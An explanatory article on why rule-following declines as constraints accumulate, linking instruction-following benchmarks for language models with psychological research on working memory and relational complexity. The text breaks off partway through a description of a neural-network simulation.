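# Why rule-following gets worse as constraints are added, in people and in language models

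## What does it mean to follow many rules at once, and how is failure counted?

Following many rules at once means producing one answer, or carrying out one action, that meets several requirements together. A nurse does this when preparing a dose, and a language model (a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that writes text in reply to a request) does it when a user wants a summary under 100 words with no bullet points. Both people and language models get worse at this as requirements are added, even when each requirement alone gives them little trouble. Psychologists have studied the problem in people for about a century, measuring how much a person can hold in mind and, more recently, how many related variables a person can handle in one mental step. Machine-learning researchers study it in language models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

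In research, a constraint is a requirement that an answer either meets or breaks. It is often called a "rule" or an "instruction". The constraint load is the number of constraints that apply at the same time.

### Fifty words in five sentences

Take this request: write exactly 50 words in five sentences, make each sentence longer than the last, and include the word "budget". It contains four constraints. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tests 15 language models on a pool of 36 kinds of rule, and all four of these are in the pool, because a short program can check each of them without judging the quality of the writing. (A "word" in that test is anything between two spaces, so "state-of-the-art" counts once.) Here is an answer that passes:

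The council met on Monday night to settle its one remaining budget. The mayor wanted new buses, and the treasurer wanted savings. They argued for three hours while the public gallery emptied. Near midnight they agreed to buy four buses and repair the old ones.

The sentences have 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 words, which add up to 50.

The keyword rule is nearly independent of the others. "Budget" can appear in any of the five sentences and uses only one of the 50 words. If the writer replaces it with "bill", the text breaks the keyword rule but still follows the other three.

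The length rules are different, because fixing one can break another. If the writer deletes "slowly" from the fourth sentence, that sentence is still longer than the third and shorter than the fifth, but the total falls to 49, so the writer has to add a word to another sentence. Adding it to the third gives the third and fourth 11 words each, which breaks the rising order. Adding it to the fifth satisfies both rules. Changing the first full stop in the original text to a comma leaves four sentences of 14, 10, 12 and 14 words, which breaks the rules on sentence count and rising length but not those on word count and the keyword.

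The length rules leave few options when combined. There are 211,876 ways to divide 50 words among five sentences, but the lengths rise from first to last in only 1,115 of them. A writer who got the total and the number of sentences right but chose the lengths at random would satisfy the rising order about once in 190 attempts.

Constraints are independent when a writer can meet each one without considering how the others are met. They interact when how the writer meets one changes what will meet another, so the writer has to solve them jointly. A writer can work through independent constraints one at a time, and can even add a forgotten keyword at the end. The five sentence lengths interact, so the writer has to find five numbers that fit together, either before writing or by repeated revision.

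Whether a constraint is independent depends on the other constraints in the request. A request that requires the word "budget" becomes impossible if another rule bans the letter "e". Length rules can also conflict, as in Vasileva's example of 50 words in six sentences of at least ten words each, which would take at least 60 words. Such conflicts are common when rules are drawn at random. The program that builds Vasileva's tests rejected as incompatible about 32% of the four-rule sets it drew and about 98% of the twelve-rule sets.

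### Two success rates

There are two ways to score a batch of answers, and they can give very different results. The per-constraint rate is the share of individual constraints that the answers meet. The all-satisfied rate is the share of answers that meet every constraint. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) compute both from the same marks, giving an answer a 1 for each rule it meets and a 0 for each it breaks. Averaging all the marks gives the first rate. For the second, they multiply the marks within each answer, so a single 0 makes the product 0, and then average the products. Other researchers use different names for the same two rates, such as "soft" and "hard" or "marginal" and "strict" satisfaction.

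The per-constraint rate alone doesn't show how failures are spread across answers. Suppose a model answers ten requests with ten rules each and breaks ten of the hundred rules, for a per-constraint rate of 90%. If it breaks one rule in each answer, no answer follows all its rules, and the all-satisfied rate is 0%. If it breaks all ten in one answer, the other nine follow all their rules, and the all-satisfied rate is 90%.

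Real results lie between the extremes. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models requests with an average of 6.8 requirements that users often state, such as keeping to a persona or staying within a scope. The models met 90.6% of the individual requirements, but the weakest model met every requirement in 53.0% of requests and the strongest in 76.5%.

The rate that matters depends on how the output will be used. A reader may forgive a summary that runs five words over its limit, but a program that expects an exact format will reject a whole file over one missing bracket, so only the all-satisfied rate matters there.

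### How small failure rates multiply

Suppose an answer meets each constraint with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance of meeting two is then p × p, and the chance of meeting all n is p^n. Each added constraint multiplies the all-satisfied rate by p, while the per-constraint rate stays at p.

To find the number of constraints at which success falls to one half, set p^n = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides. That gives n × ln(p) = ln(0.5), and so

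n = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

| Chance of meeting each constraint | All 5 met | All 10 met | All 20 met | All 50 met | Success falls to one half at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% | 6.6 constraints |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 13.5 constraints |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 69 constraints |

When the failure rate per rule is small, the number of rules at which the chance of meeting them all drops to 50% is roughly 0.69 divided by that rate, so halving the rate about doubles the number. When the rules differ in difficulty, the chance of meeting them all is the product of their separate probabilities. If a model meets one rule only half the time, it can't meet all of them more than half the time, however easy the others are.

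The half-success point of 6.6 comes from a calculation with no capacity limit, in which the fiftieth rule is exactly as easy to meet as the first. But an observer who watched a system succeed with five rules and mostly fail with eight might conclude that it has a capacity of about seven. Vasileva reports the same statistic for each model, the smallest number of constraints at which the all-satisfied rate drops below 50%, and argues that multiplication alone is enough to produce this kind of collapse.

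Psychologists have long used a similar measure called memory span, the longest list that a person can repeat back correctly half of the time. EBSCO's *Memory span* credits H. Sherman Oberly with finding in 1927 that people could repeat seven digits in half of their tests. Someone who got each digit right with probability 0.906, independently of the rest, would have the same span. Human memory almost certainly does not work that way, but a span of seven alone cannot rule it out, so an argument for a real limit needs other evidence.

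In the formula, p has to be the success rate measured with all the instructions present. Harada and colleagues gave language models up to ten compatible instructions and tried to predict how often the models would follow all of them by multiplying the success rates of the individual instructions. With rates measured on each instruction alone, the prediction for ten instructions was off by 34 percentage points on average. With rates measured while the other nine were present, it was off by 2. Multiplying the rates was therefore sound, but the rates themselves changed as instructions were added, and the formula doesn't explain why.

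The other condition is that failures must be statistically independent. Rules that don't interact can still fail together, because the writer is tired or the topic is awkward. Xu and colleagues took each model's success rate on single constraints, p, and used p^n to predict its success rate on two and three. Every model beat the prediction, on average by 3 points at two constraints and 6 at three. They attributed this to hard tasks, where several constraints fail at once, leaving fewer failures in the other tasks than independence would predict.

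The formula p^n doesn't apply when constraints interact. For example, the chance of writing five sentences of increasing length isn't fixed, because it depends on how the writer tries to reach 50 words. A good plan satisfies all three rules together, while a bad one can make that impossible.

### Working memory, transformer attention and instruction training

Working memory is the small store of information that a person keeps available while thinking. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* reports that its contents last about 15 to 20 seconds unless rehearsed, and that estimates of its capacity have fallen from George Miller's seven chunks, plus or minus two, to Nelson Cowan's four, plus or minus one. A chunk is a group of elements that a person treats as one thing, such as the digits 1, 9, 4 and 5 when remembered as a year rather than as four separate digits. Someone writing the 50-word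 paragraph about buses in their head uses this store for the rules, the running total and the length of the previous sentence, while also thinking about the subject.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads the request and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. It does not go back to change a token, but many current models write out lengthy working before the answer, where they can draft and count. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design built around an operation called attention. At each step, attention gives each earlier token a numerical weight and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. A model performs many of these operations in parallel and in successive layers. The weights in each operation add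 up to one, so more weight on one passage leaves less for the rest.

Attention in a language model is different from human attention, despite the shared name. The model also doesn't have to remember the rules as a person would, because they stay in its input. The word "budget" in a rule is as available when the model writes the last sentence as when it writes the first, though the model may not make good use of it by then.

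A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It can then continue a passage but does not reliably do what a user asks. In instruction training, developers train it further on requests paired with good replies. They often also have it produce its own replies and reward the ones that a person, a program or another model scores well. The model learns to follow rules from these examples, so the developers' choice of examples determines which combinations of rules it is trained on.

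### Three accounts of the decline

The arithmetic takes p as given and does not explain why it is below one, or why it should fall as constraints accumulate. Researchers have offered three main explanations. Each applies to both people and models, and gives a different reason why a writer might hand in 49 words.

According to the capacity account, a system can hold or combine only so much at once. The writer had to manage the target, the running total and the sentence lengths, and lost one of them. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes the working memory of language models as having a limit similar to the human one. If this is right, the per-constraint rate should stay steady up to some load and then fall, and emphasis or reminders should do little to change where the fall begins. Interacting constraints should reach the limit first because the system has to hold them together, whereas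 it can work through a long list of independent rules one at a time. Splitting the problem into smaller steps should help a good deal.

On the attention account, people and models still have access to the rules but give them too little weight when they apply. The writer could have recited the 50-word rule on request, but was busy wording the last sentence. If this is right, people and models will break rules they can state correctly, and failures will depend on where a rule appears, how much else competes with it and how long ago it came up. Repeating or highlighting a rule just before it applies should prevent many of these failures, even if the number of rules stays the same.

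According to the training-distribution account, rule-following gets worse because of a lack of practice with particular combinations of rules. The writer has counted words before and has included keywords before, but has seldom done both while making every sentence longer than the last. If this account is right, failures should begin where practice becomes rare, and familiar combinations should still succeed at numbers of rules where new ones fail. *Instruction Capacity* cites a project called RECAST, which starts from the premise that models fail when given more than ten explicit requirements and that existing datasets contain no more than ten per example. Training a model on examples with more requirements should then raise the number it can follow before performance declines, without any change to its design.

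These accounts can all be true to some degree, and in people the first two accounts are hard to distinguish. *Regulating Memory Use* describes an older view of working memory capacity as a structural limit on how much a person can maintain, and newer evidence that ties it to attentional control, the ability to keep a goal in mind and resist distraction. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, many theories attribute the limit itself to attention. They suppose that people have a fixed amount of general-purpose attentional resource, enough to keep a few chunks active. In a language model, those two accounts are in principle easier to distinguish, because a researcher can read the attention weights and change them.

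## How many related variables can a person handle at once?

Memory span is a poor guide to how hard it is to find five rising sentence lengths that total 50, because repeating a list only requires a person to keep the items in order. In *Processing Capacity Defined by Relational Complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) proposed measuring relational complexity, the number of variables a person must consider together in a single mental step. They estimated that adults can handle about four at once.

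They illustrate the difference between storing and processing with the sum 79 + 86. After adding 9 and 6 to get 15, a person has to remember the 5 while adding the tens. The 5 is only stored, because it doesn't affect the next calculation. The 9 and the 6 were processed, because they jointly determined the 15. Relational complexity counts only variables that jointly determine a result and excludes items in storage.

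### Counting the variables

A relation has slots, which logicians call arguments. "Bigger than" has two, one for the bigger thing and one for the smaller. Each slot is a separate variable because many things can fill it (a horse and a mouse, or a whale and a dolphin). A relation's complexity is the number of slots it has.

Halford and colleagues use the example of choosing a restaurant. If the choice depends only on how much money a person has, it involves two variables, money and restaurant. The importance of the occasion might also matter, especially when the person has plenty of money, which makes three. Hunger might make the person more extravagant, but only if they aren't really poor, which makes four. The person then can't decide how hunger should affect the choice without also considering money.

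| Variables | Name | Example | Rough age at which children manage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unary | Fido is a dog | 1 |
| 2 | Binary | A horse is bigger than a mouse | 2 |
| 3 | Ternary | 3 + 2 = 5, where any two numbers fix the third | 5 |
| 4 | Quaternary | 4/8 = 3/6, where any three numbers fix the fourth | 11 |

The amount of information in a slot makes no difference. "Cat" carries one bit if the only alternative is "dog", and five bits if there are 32 equally likely animals, but it fills one slot either way. A slot whose content never changes doesn't count. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, the same authors' reply to their critics, illustrates this with two sets of equations. The first is x + 4 = 7, x + 3 = 7, x + 4 = 8 and x + 3 = 8. In the second, x + 1 equals 7, 8, 5 or 6. Every equation has five symbols, but someone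 solving the first set has to deal with three changing numbers, and someone solving the second has only two because the 1 stays the same.

By this measure, a string of seven digits is no more complex than a string of three. If a person remembers each digit together with its position, every pair has two variables, however long the string. The same reasoning applies to a long list of independent rules. A nurse checking twelve requirements one by one may forget one of them, but the other eleven don't make any single check harder.

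A task's score is the number of variables in its most complex step, assuming that people use the least demanding strategy available. Counting peas in a box takes many steps but has a low score, because each step involves few variables.

One reason to expect a large relation to be harder to handle than several small ones is that it allows more combinations for the same total number of slots. If each slot can be filled in ten ways, a relation with four slots has 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 possible combinations, while two separate relations with two slots each have 100 + 100 = 200.

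### Combining two premises

Transitive inference is the theory's best-studied example. Suppose someone reads that John is smarter than Stan and that Tom is smarter than John, and has to rank all three.

1. "John is smarter than Stan" relates two people. It leaves John in either first or second place.
2. "Tom is smarter than John" also relates two people. Taken alone, it leaves John in either second or third place.
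3. Only second place fits both statements, so Tom must be first and Stan third. The reader now has an ordered triple, Tom, John, Stan, and had to consider three variables together to get it.
4. To conclude that Tom is smarter than Stan, the reader can ignore John, which brings the number back to two.

The load should therefore peak at the third step. Halford and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment in which Murray Maybery, John Bain and Halford tested this prediction with adults. Participants read one premise, then another, and then judged whether a further statement agreed with them. At some point they heard a tone and had to say "beep" as quickly as possible. The researchers took a slower response as a sign of a heavier load. In a control task, the premises had nobody in common, as in "Tom is smarter than John, Peter is smarter than Stan", so participants had nothing to combine.

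People responded to the tone more slowly while working on the later premise, but only when they had to integrate it with the earlier one. Negative wording ("John is not as tall as Tom"), the main source of difficulty according to earlier theories, was less demanding than integration. Both tasks had two premises, so the amount of reading can't explain the difference. The experiment is good evidence that considering variables jointly takes effort, but it involved only three variables, so it couldn't show how many a person can handle at once.

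### Chunking, segmentation and what remains

People understand plenty of ideas that involve more than four variables. Halford and colleagues attribute this to chunking and segmentation.

Speed relates distance and time, so reasoning about all of them involves three variables. A driver who reads 60 km/h from a dial has combined, or chunked, them into one. The driver can then use speed as a single variable to think about acceleration, and chunk acceleration in turn to think about force. But a chunk hides the relations inside it, so the driver has to go back to all three variables to work out how the speed changes if the car covers twice the distance in half the time. Chunks also take time to learn, because a person has to experience the same elements together repeatedly.

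Segmentation replaces one large step with several small ones. The writer of the 50-word paragraph can choose the lengths one at a time, adding each to a running total and giving the last sentence whatever remains. Each addition involves three numbers, and each check that the sentences are getting longer involves two. But a writer who starts with 9, 10, 11 and 12 has used 42 words and has 8 left for a sentence that needs at least 13. A better plan is to start from the average length, ten, and spread the other lengths evenly around it. Thinking of that plan, though, requires seeing how the total, the number of sentences and the rising order affect one another.

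Planning can therefore be the hardest part of a task whose individual steps are easy. The psychologist John Sweller gives this puzzle: if five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow? If Sunday is day 1 and tomorrow is day x, the day before yesterday is x − 3. Friday is day 6, so x − 3 + 5 = 6, which makes x 4 and tomorrow Wednesday. The algebra is trivial for anyone who has learned the steps, and most of the difficulty is in working out how the phrases relate so that you can write the equation.

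Because people chunk and segment whenever they can, counting every variable in a task would exaggerate its load. Halford and colleagues count only the variables that remain after a relation has been reduced as far as possible without losing information. Their example uses three facts: John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. These facts involve three variables (person, game and place), but their effective complexity is two because they can be split into one list of who played what and another of where each game took place. Joining the lists recovers exactly the original facts.

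Adding a fourth fact, that Mark also played soccer at the school, means the second list has soccer at both the park and the school. Joining the lists now produces a false statement, that John played soccer at the school. Splitting the facts by person or by place also produces false statements. The effective complexity has risen to three, because the place no longer depends on the game alone but on the person and the game together. In this small example, one extra fact is enough to turn independent constraints into interacting ones.

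A task may be reducible in principle and still overload people who have no procedure for reducing it. Sentences are one way to test this. "The clown that the teacher that the actor liked watched laughed" has five roles: who liked whom, who watched whom, and who laughed. English speakers can't assign most of the nouns to roles until they reach the verbs at the end. "The actor liked the teacher that watched the clown that laughed" has the same five roles, but a reader can fill them from left to right.

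In 1994, Glenda Andrews and Halford asked people to rate how easy it was to understand sentences with and without nested clauses. People found sentences harder as the number of roles increased, and the increase was steeper for nested sentences. They called a sentence incomprehensible only when it had four or five roles. Of those judgements, 88% were about sentences with five roles, and 96% of those were about nested ones. The number of roles therefore mattered most when people couldn't deal with them in sequence.

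### From three-way to five-way interactions

In 1998 the estimate of four rested largely on an analogy between chunks and variables. Halford and colleagues argued that both are independent units of information of any size, so they drew on studies of recall and visual scanning in which people handled three to five chunks. They also cited a survey, based only on self-report, of 30 academics and graduate students who were used to interpreting statistical interactions. Asked for the most complex interaction they could interpret with confidence, ten said two-way, fourteen said three-way and six said four-way.

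Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested this ability directly in *How many variables can humans process?* Each problem showed a bar graph of invented results on an everyday topic and an incomplete description, which participants had to complete to match the bars. The 30 participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with this kind of data.

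A statistical interaction exists when the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, there is a two-way interaction if people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones and this preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. If that difference in preference between carrot and chocolate is larger for iced cakes than for plain ones, there is a three-way interaction. Interpreting it requires considering freshness, flavour and icing together, so the task, by design, cannot be split into smaller steps.

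Larger interactions also need larger graphs. Each variable had two values, so a full two-way graph has 4 bars, a three-way graph 8 and a four-way graph 16. If people did worse on four-way problems, they might simply have had too much to read and remember. To separate the amount of material from the number of variables that must be considered together, the experimenters compared a three-way problem with two two-way problems (8 bars in each case) and a four-way problem with two three-way problems (16 bars in each case). They also kept the amount of text about equal. Someone solving two three-way problems can finish one before starting the other, but someone solving a four-way problem has to consider all four variables together. An experimenter studying rule-following might similarly compare a long list of independent rules with a shorter list of interacting ones.

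Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way problems, and performance on five-way problems was no better than chance. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) reports that confidence also fell, and quotes participants on the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." The evidence is strongest for the step from three to four, where the matched problems rule out the amount of information as the cause. A five-way interaction has 32 combinations of values, and even experienced researchers get little practice with interactions of that size, so this experiment alone doesn't exclude unfamiliarity as part of the cause.

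The exact number depends on how the variables are counted. In 1998, Halford and colleagues counted the outcome as a variable, so a three-way interaction related four variables. In 2005, they treated the difference between a pair of bars, such as the preference for fresh cake, as a single unit, and called a four-way interaction a four-variable problem. Under the 1998 method, it would have five variables. The results fit a limit of about four or five. Halford and colleagues had always described the limit as soft, with errors increasing gradually beyond it.

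They also expected that someone who can't represent all the variables would sometimes solve a simpler problem instead, like a researcher who runs an experiment with three factors but analyses them two at a time. Most of the researcher's conclusions will be right, and only the three-way interaction will be missing. Halford gave the example of a worker coordinating firefighters, who may leave some factors out under time pressure. The worker can then make the wrong decision despite getting most of the parts right.

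### A puzzle with fixed rules, and tests with children

Damian Birney and colleagues developed the Latin Square Task to vary relational complexity without changing the rules. The puzzle is a four-by-four grid partly filled with four shapes, and each shape must appear exactly once in every row and column. The person works out which shape belongs in a marked cell.

If the rest of the row contains a circle, a square and a triangle, the cell must contain a cross, and the person can ignore the columns. If the row contains only a circle and a square, and the column contains a triangle, the person must combine the two to get the same answer. The hardest cells require information from beyond their own row and column. For instance, the row may need a cross, and the person can place it only by noticing that a cross already appears in the column of every other empty cell. The same two rules apply throughout,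 so the number of constraints stays constant while the amount of information to combine increases. The control isn't perfect, because a person could rule out the columns one by one, which would leave more intermediate results to remember.

The ages in the table come from a large body of research on children, some of which used a similar control. In work that Andrews and Halford report in *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective When Assessments Are Based on Actual Cognitive Processes*, children saw pairs of coloured blocks, with A above B, B above C, and so on down to E. They had to work out whether B or D was higher, and then where C belonged. Among children who had placed B and D correctly, the share who also placed C correctly rose from 42% at age four to 95% at age six. In an earlier study by Halford, children under five nearly always succeeded when they could use one relation at a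 time, but rarely succeeded when they had to consider two in one decision. Children over five could do both.

Andrews also tested children aged four to eight on six kinds of task, including transitive inference, understanding relative clauses and sorting things into classes and subclasses. A single underlying factor accounted for performance on all of them. Scores on that factor correlated at 0.80 with age, 0.79 with fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems) and 0.66 with working memory. A second study with slightly different tasks gave the same result. But almost any ability that grows between four and eight will correlate with age, so these figures don't show that a growing capacity causes the improvement.

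Stronger evidence comes from a prediction Halford made in 1993 about a balance scale, which tips according to both the weights and their distances from the centre. Halford predicted that children aged two and three could judge the scale by weight alone or by distance alone, because each comparison has two variables, but that they couldn't use both until about five. Rival theories held that children couldn't make even the simple comparisons until three and a half or later. Later experiments by Halford's group confirmed both parts of the prediction.

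### Objections and replies

Halford and colleagues published the theory in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints commentaries by other researchers alongside articles. Several commentators accepted that the number of related variables matters but doubted that anyone could count them objectively.

Juan Pascual-Leone objected that a proportion such as 4/12 = 32/96 should score six rather than four, because a person also has to represent the ratios and their equality. He was more troubled by chunking and segmentation. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Halford and colleagues count eight variables in the first move with four discs, and they explain people's ability to solve it by saying that players treat several discs as one. Pascual-Leone called such explanations "theoretical loopholes" because,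 without rules for when chunking occurs, they can account for any success above the limit.

The authors replied that the score depends on what a person does. Someone who works out the two ratios separately and then compares them never handles more than three variables at once, although understanding why that method works takes four. In response to the loopholes, they pointed to the reduction test and to the principle that people can't process interacting variables separately. They also required researchers to establish the strategy independently before scoring a task. This answer is fair for transitive inference, which psychologists have analysed in detail, and for the bar graphs, which were built to prevent shortcuts. It helps less with an everyday request containing eight rules, where nobody knows what strategy the writer is using.

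The number of variables a child has to relate in a task can depend on the child's strategy, as a dispute between Halford and colleagues and the developmental psychologist Usha Goswami shows. Goswami had found that young children could match the smallest, middle and largest cups in one set to those in another, and four-year-olds were right 86% of the time. Halford and colleagues calculated that a child who ignored the order and just chose the cup closest in size would be right 78% of the time. Goswami replied that their theory had no independent test of success, because they took young children's failures as evidence that the children couldn't relate three variables but looked for a simpler strategy whenever the children succeeded.

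Other critics thought that knowledge explained more than capacity did. Sweller noted that one version of the Tower of Hanoi could be 16 times as hard as another with the same logical structure, depending on the story used to present it. Halford and colleagues answered that people can still use different mental steps on tasks with the same structure, as they do with the weekday puzzle and its equation.

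In an experiment by Dedre Gentner and Mary Jo Rattermann, a child watched an adult hide a sticker under one of three objects arranged by size, then looked for a sticker under the object in the same relative position in another set. One of the other objects in the child's set was a decoy, the same size as the object hiding the adult's sticker. Three-year-olds found the sticker 43% of the time and five-year-olds 82%. But when the experimenters taught three-year-olds to call the objects Daddy, Mommy and Baby, their score rose to 84%. Four to eight weeks later these children still scored 62%, compared with 28% for children who hadn't learned the labels.

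In their reply, Halford and colleagues suggested that the children had chunked the objects, comparing one with "the rest". A child who can tell only the smallest object from the others will be right every time the smallest is the answer and half the time otherwise, or about 67% overall. Children scored well above that with labels. Halford and colleagues added that a child could then unpack the chunk and make another two-variable comparison. That would allow a higher score, but it also makes the finding hard to count against the theory.

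They had better evidence in their own training studies. Children who had been trained until they fully mastered the materials and procedures still found the versions with more variables much harder, especially if they were younger. Training helped only once children had reached the age at which the theory says they have enough capacity. The researchers argued that capacity and knowledge interact, and didn't claim that capacity matters more. Taken together, the experiments support that view, because a few minutes of teaching can change which relations a child notices, but practice doesn't remove every effect of complexity.

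Margaret Chalmers and Brendan McGonigle questioned whether people need to process several variables in parallel. Monkeys and young children who have learned to choose A over B, B over C and so on will often choose B over D, and a series of simple preferences can produce this behaviour. They also argued that, by Halford and colleagues' logic, putting eight objects in order would require relating eight variables at once, which seven-year-olds plainly don't do.

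The authors agreed that people work serially whenever they can. A person can put eight objects in order of size, for example, without considering more than three of them in one step. Someone who knows that A is bigger than C, and then learns that A is bigger than B, is left with two possible orders, ABC and ACB. Learning that B is bigger than C shows that the order is ABC, and the remaining objects can be placed in the same way. The authors also pointed out that even pigeons pass the preference test, and can do so simply by learning which items are rewarded. Passing it therefore doesn't show that an animal or a child has combined any premises.

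## Why is the human limit so low?

A limit of about four chunks in working memory, or about four related variables, seems odd for a brain that remembers thousands of words and faces for decades. Psychologists disagree about the cause. People may run out of places to put new items, spread a limited resource too thinly over them, or keep the items but mix them up. The cause matters for rule-following because it determines whether someone needs a reminder of a forgotten rule or help telling two rules apart.

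### What Miller's seven and Cowan's four measured

In *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, Miller (1956) drew the number seven from two kinds of experiment. The first tested absolute judgement, in which a person hears or sees one stimulus at a time and says which member of a known set it is. In a study by Pollack, listeners gave each tone a number and then learned the right answer. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but they often made mistakes with five or more.

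Miller expressed these results in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of equally likely options. As Pollack added tones, the information in the listeners' answers rose to about 2.5 bits and levelled off, as if they could sort tones into about six classes without error. Changing the range of frequencies about twentyfold made almost no difference. Someone who could tell apart five high tones in one series and five low tones in another still couldn't identify all ten together. Across the single qualities researchers had tested, including loudness, saltiness and the size of squares, the limit averaged 2.6 bits.

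The other experiments measured memory span, which is about seven items for many kinds of material. The amount of information in each item makes little difference. Seven digits carry about 23 bits and seven English words about 70, yet people can remember roughly as many words as digits. Miller concluded that memory is limited by the number of chunks, however much information each one contains. He suspected that this limit resembled the limit on judgement only by coincidence.

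Cowan's lower figure comes from stricter tests. People who repeat seven digits can group them or recognise familiar sequences. Cowan's limit appears when experimenters minimise grouping and help from long-term memory, according to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*. In *The Magical Mystery Four* (2010), Cowan describes a central store of three to five meaningful items in young adults. He distinguishes this store from the ability to repeat a list, which depends more on the task.

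Neither figure translates directly into a number of rules, because a familiar rule may take up one chunk while a new rule with several conditions may take up several. *Working Memory Capacity as a Dynamic Process* (Simmering and Perone, 2013) surveyed 50 papers on how capacity develops and found that capacity nearly always rose with age, but that estimates of it differed markedly between tasks.

### Forgetting, blurring and mixing up

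A total score can't show why people fail, so researchers look at the kinds of mistake they make. Soni and Frank describe a common test in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*. A person sees several coloured bars, each at a different angle. After a delay, one bar reappears in grey, and the person points to its original colour on a continuous colour wheel. The error is the distance between the answer and the right colour. The main theories predict different patterns of error.

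| Theory | What happens as bars are added | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed slots | A few bars are stored precisely and the rest are lost | Guesses spread evenly around the wheel |
| Shared resource | Every bar is stored, but less precisely | Answers scattered more widely around the right colour |
| Binding or interference | Colours stay in memory but become attached to the wrong bars | Answers close to the colour of another bar |

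People's errors often look like a mixture of precise answers and random guesses, as the slot theory predicts. Bejjanki and Taylor (2026) found a similar pattern in movement. In *On the limit*, they asked people to learn which way to adjust their aim for each of several targets, and varied the number of targets. In one experiment, people kept using deliberate strategies but levelled off at about 50% of the required adjustment. A model in which people remember the adjustments for a fixed number of targets and guess randomly for the rest predicted this result.

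Supporters of the resource theory reply that a very imprecise memory can look like a guess. Their best evidence is that precision falls steadily as more items are displayed, whereas a simple slot model predicts that any item in a slot should stay sharp. The two theories are harder to separate if people can merge similar items. In work by Matthew Nassar and colleagues that Soni and Frank discuss, people appeared to store similar colours as one chunk, especially when there were more items. They remembered the merged colours less exactly but had more room for the others. For example, a red bar is easier to remember beside two shades of green than beside a green bar and a pink one. The same person's errors can therefore fit the slot model with one display and the resource theory with another.

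Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested the third theory with lists of words. People made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly chose another word from the same list and very rarely one that hadn't been on it. They knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which word went where. Oberauer analysed the answers with two models, one treating memory as all-or-nothing and the other as a matter of degree. In both analyses, longer lists harmed memory for the bindings between words and their places but left memory for the words themselves intact. People already knew the words, though, and memory for unfamiliar shapes might not hold up so well.

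A nurse who made a binding error would remember two drugs and two doses but give each drug at the other's dose. Asking the nurse to list the drugs and the doses separately wouldn't reveal the problem. Binding may also help explain why interacting constraints are hard, since a writer given five sentence lengths has to remember which length belongs to which sentence as well as the lengths themselves.

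### Low capacity as the price of generalisation

These theories describe how memory fails but don't explain why evolution or learning hasn't produced a larger memory. In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and colleagues argue that the limit is low because of a tradeoff between memory capacity and the ability to deal with new situations. Miller suspected it was a coincidence that short-term memory and absolute judgment both have limits of about seven, but they think the two limits have the same cause.

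Suppose a brain has to represent a coloured square at some position on a screen. It could use a different pattern of activity, or code, for every combination of colour and position. With 256 colours and 256 positions, that would take 65,536 codes, and the person would have to learn each one. Separate codes for colours and positions would take only 512, and could represent combinations the person had never seen. It also helps if similar things have similar codes. Someone who learns that red berries are poisonous can then be wary of orange ones without trying them.

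The same economies cause confusion when several items appear together. If a red square is above a green one, the codes for red, green, top and bottom are all active, but they would be equally active if the squares changed places. The brain therefore has to form a temporary link between each colour and its position. Even with those links, a small disturbance can turn the code for red into the code for orange, because the two are similar. A person who sees only a red square then reports a slightly wrong colour, but if the display also has an orange square, they may pick the wrong square. Each added item makes it more likely that two items are similar enough to be confused in this way.

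People can avoid the confusion by dealing with items one at a time, which is slower. With enough practice, they can also form a dedicated code for a combination that keeps coming up. Frankland and colleagues interpret Miller's chunks this way. As with segmentation, dealing with items one at a time is much less useful when constraints interact.

Frankland and colleagues measure how easily codes could be confused by counting the bits in which they differ. For N codes of K bits each, the smallest difference between any two can be at most

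K − log₂(N) + 1.

For 1,000 codes of 1,000 bits, this gives a spacing of about 991 bits. If the codes instead represent evenly spaced points on a line, neighbouring codes differ by K / (N − 1), or about one bit, and a single error can turn one into another. The best possible spacing for binary codes in this case is actually 500 bits, so the comparison overstates the effect of similarity. But a system with that spacing could still correct 249 errors in a code, while one with a spacing of one bit can't correct any.

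They then simulated the trade-off. Each item in the simulation had two features, and each feature could take 256 values. When the model received a probe, it scored every item in the current set by how close its value was:

score = exp(−2 × distance / μ).

A perfect match scores 1, and μ controls how quickly the score falls with distance. If μ is 16, an item eight steps away scores 0.37. In a set of two random items, the other item is rarely that close. In a set that uses all 256 values, up to 16 other items are within eight steps, and the model can easily choose one of them.

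In the generalisation test, the model judged which of two items was more similar to a new probe. In the identification test, it was given one feature of an item and had to supply the other. When the codes for neighbouring values had almost nothing in common, the model identified items perfectly even in sets of 256 (8 bits), but did badly on the similarity test. Making the codes more alike improved its similarity judgements up to a point, but identification fell towards a limit of about 3 bits for every set size. That is eight alternatives, close to Miller's seven. The model stored each item's two features together throughout, so temporary links weren't enough to remove the limit.

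### Testing the argument

To compare the theory with human data, Frankland and colleagues built a neural network that gave similar codes to similar colours, positions, tones and numbers. It formed temporary links by strengthening the connections between units that were active together. They tested it on three tasks that Miller had discussed.

- In a visual memory task, the network was nearly perfect with up to three or four coloured squares and then declined sharply, as people do. Its precision also fell gradually as squares were added, so it reproduced evidence for both slots and shared resources.
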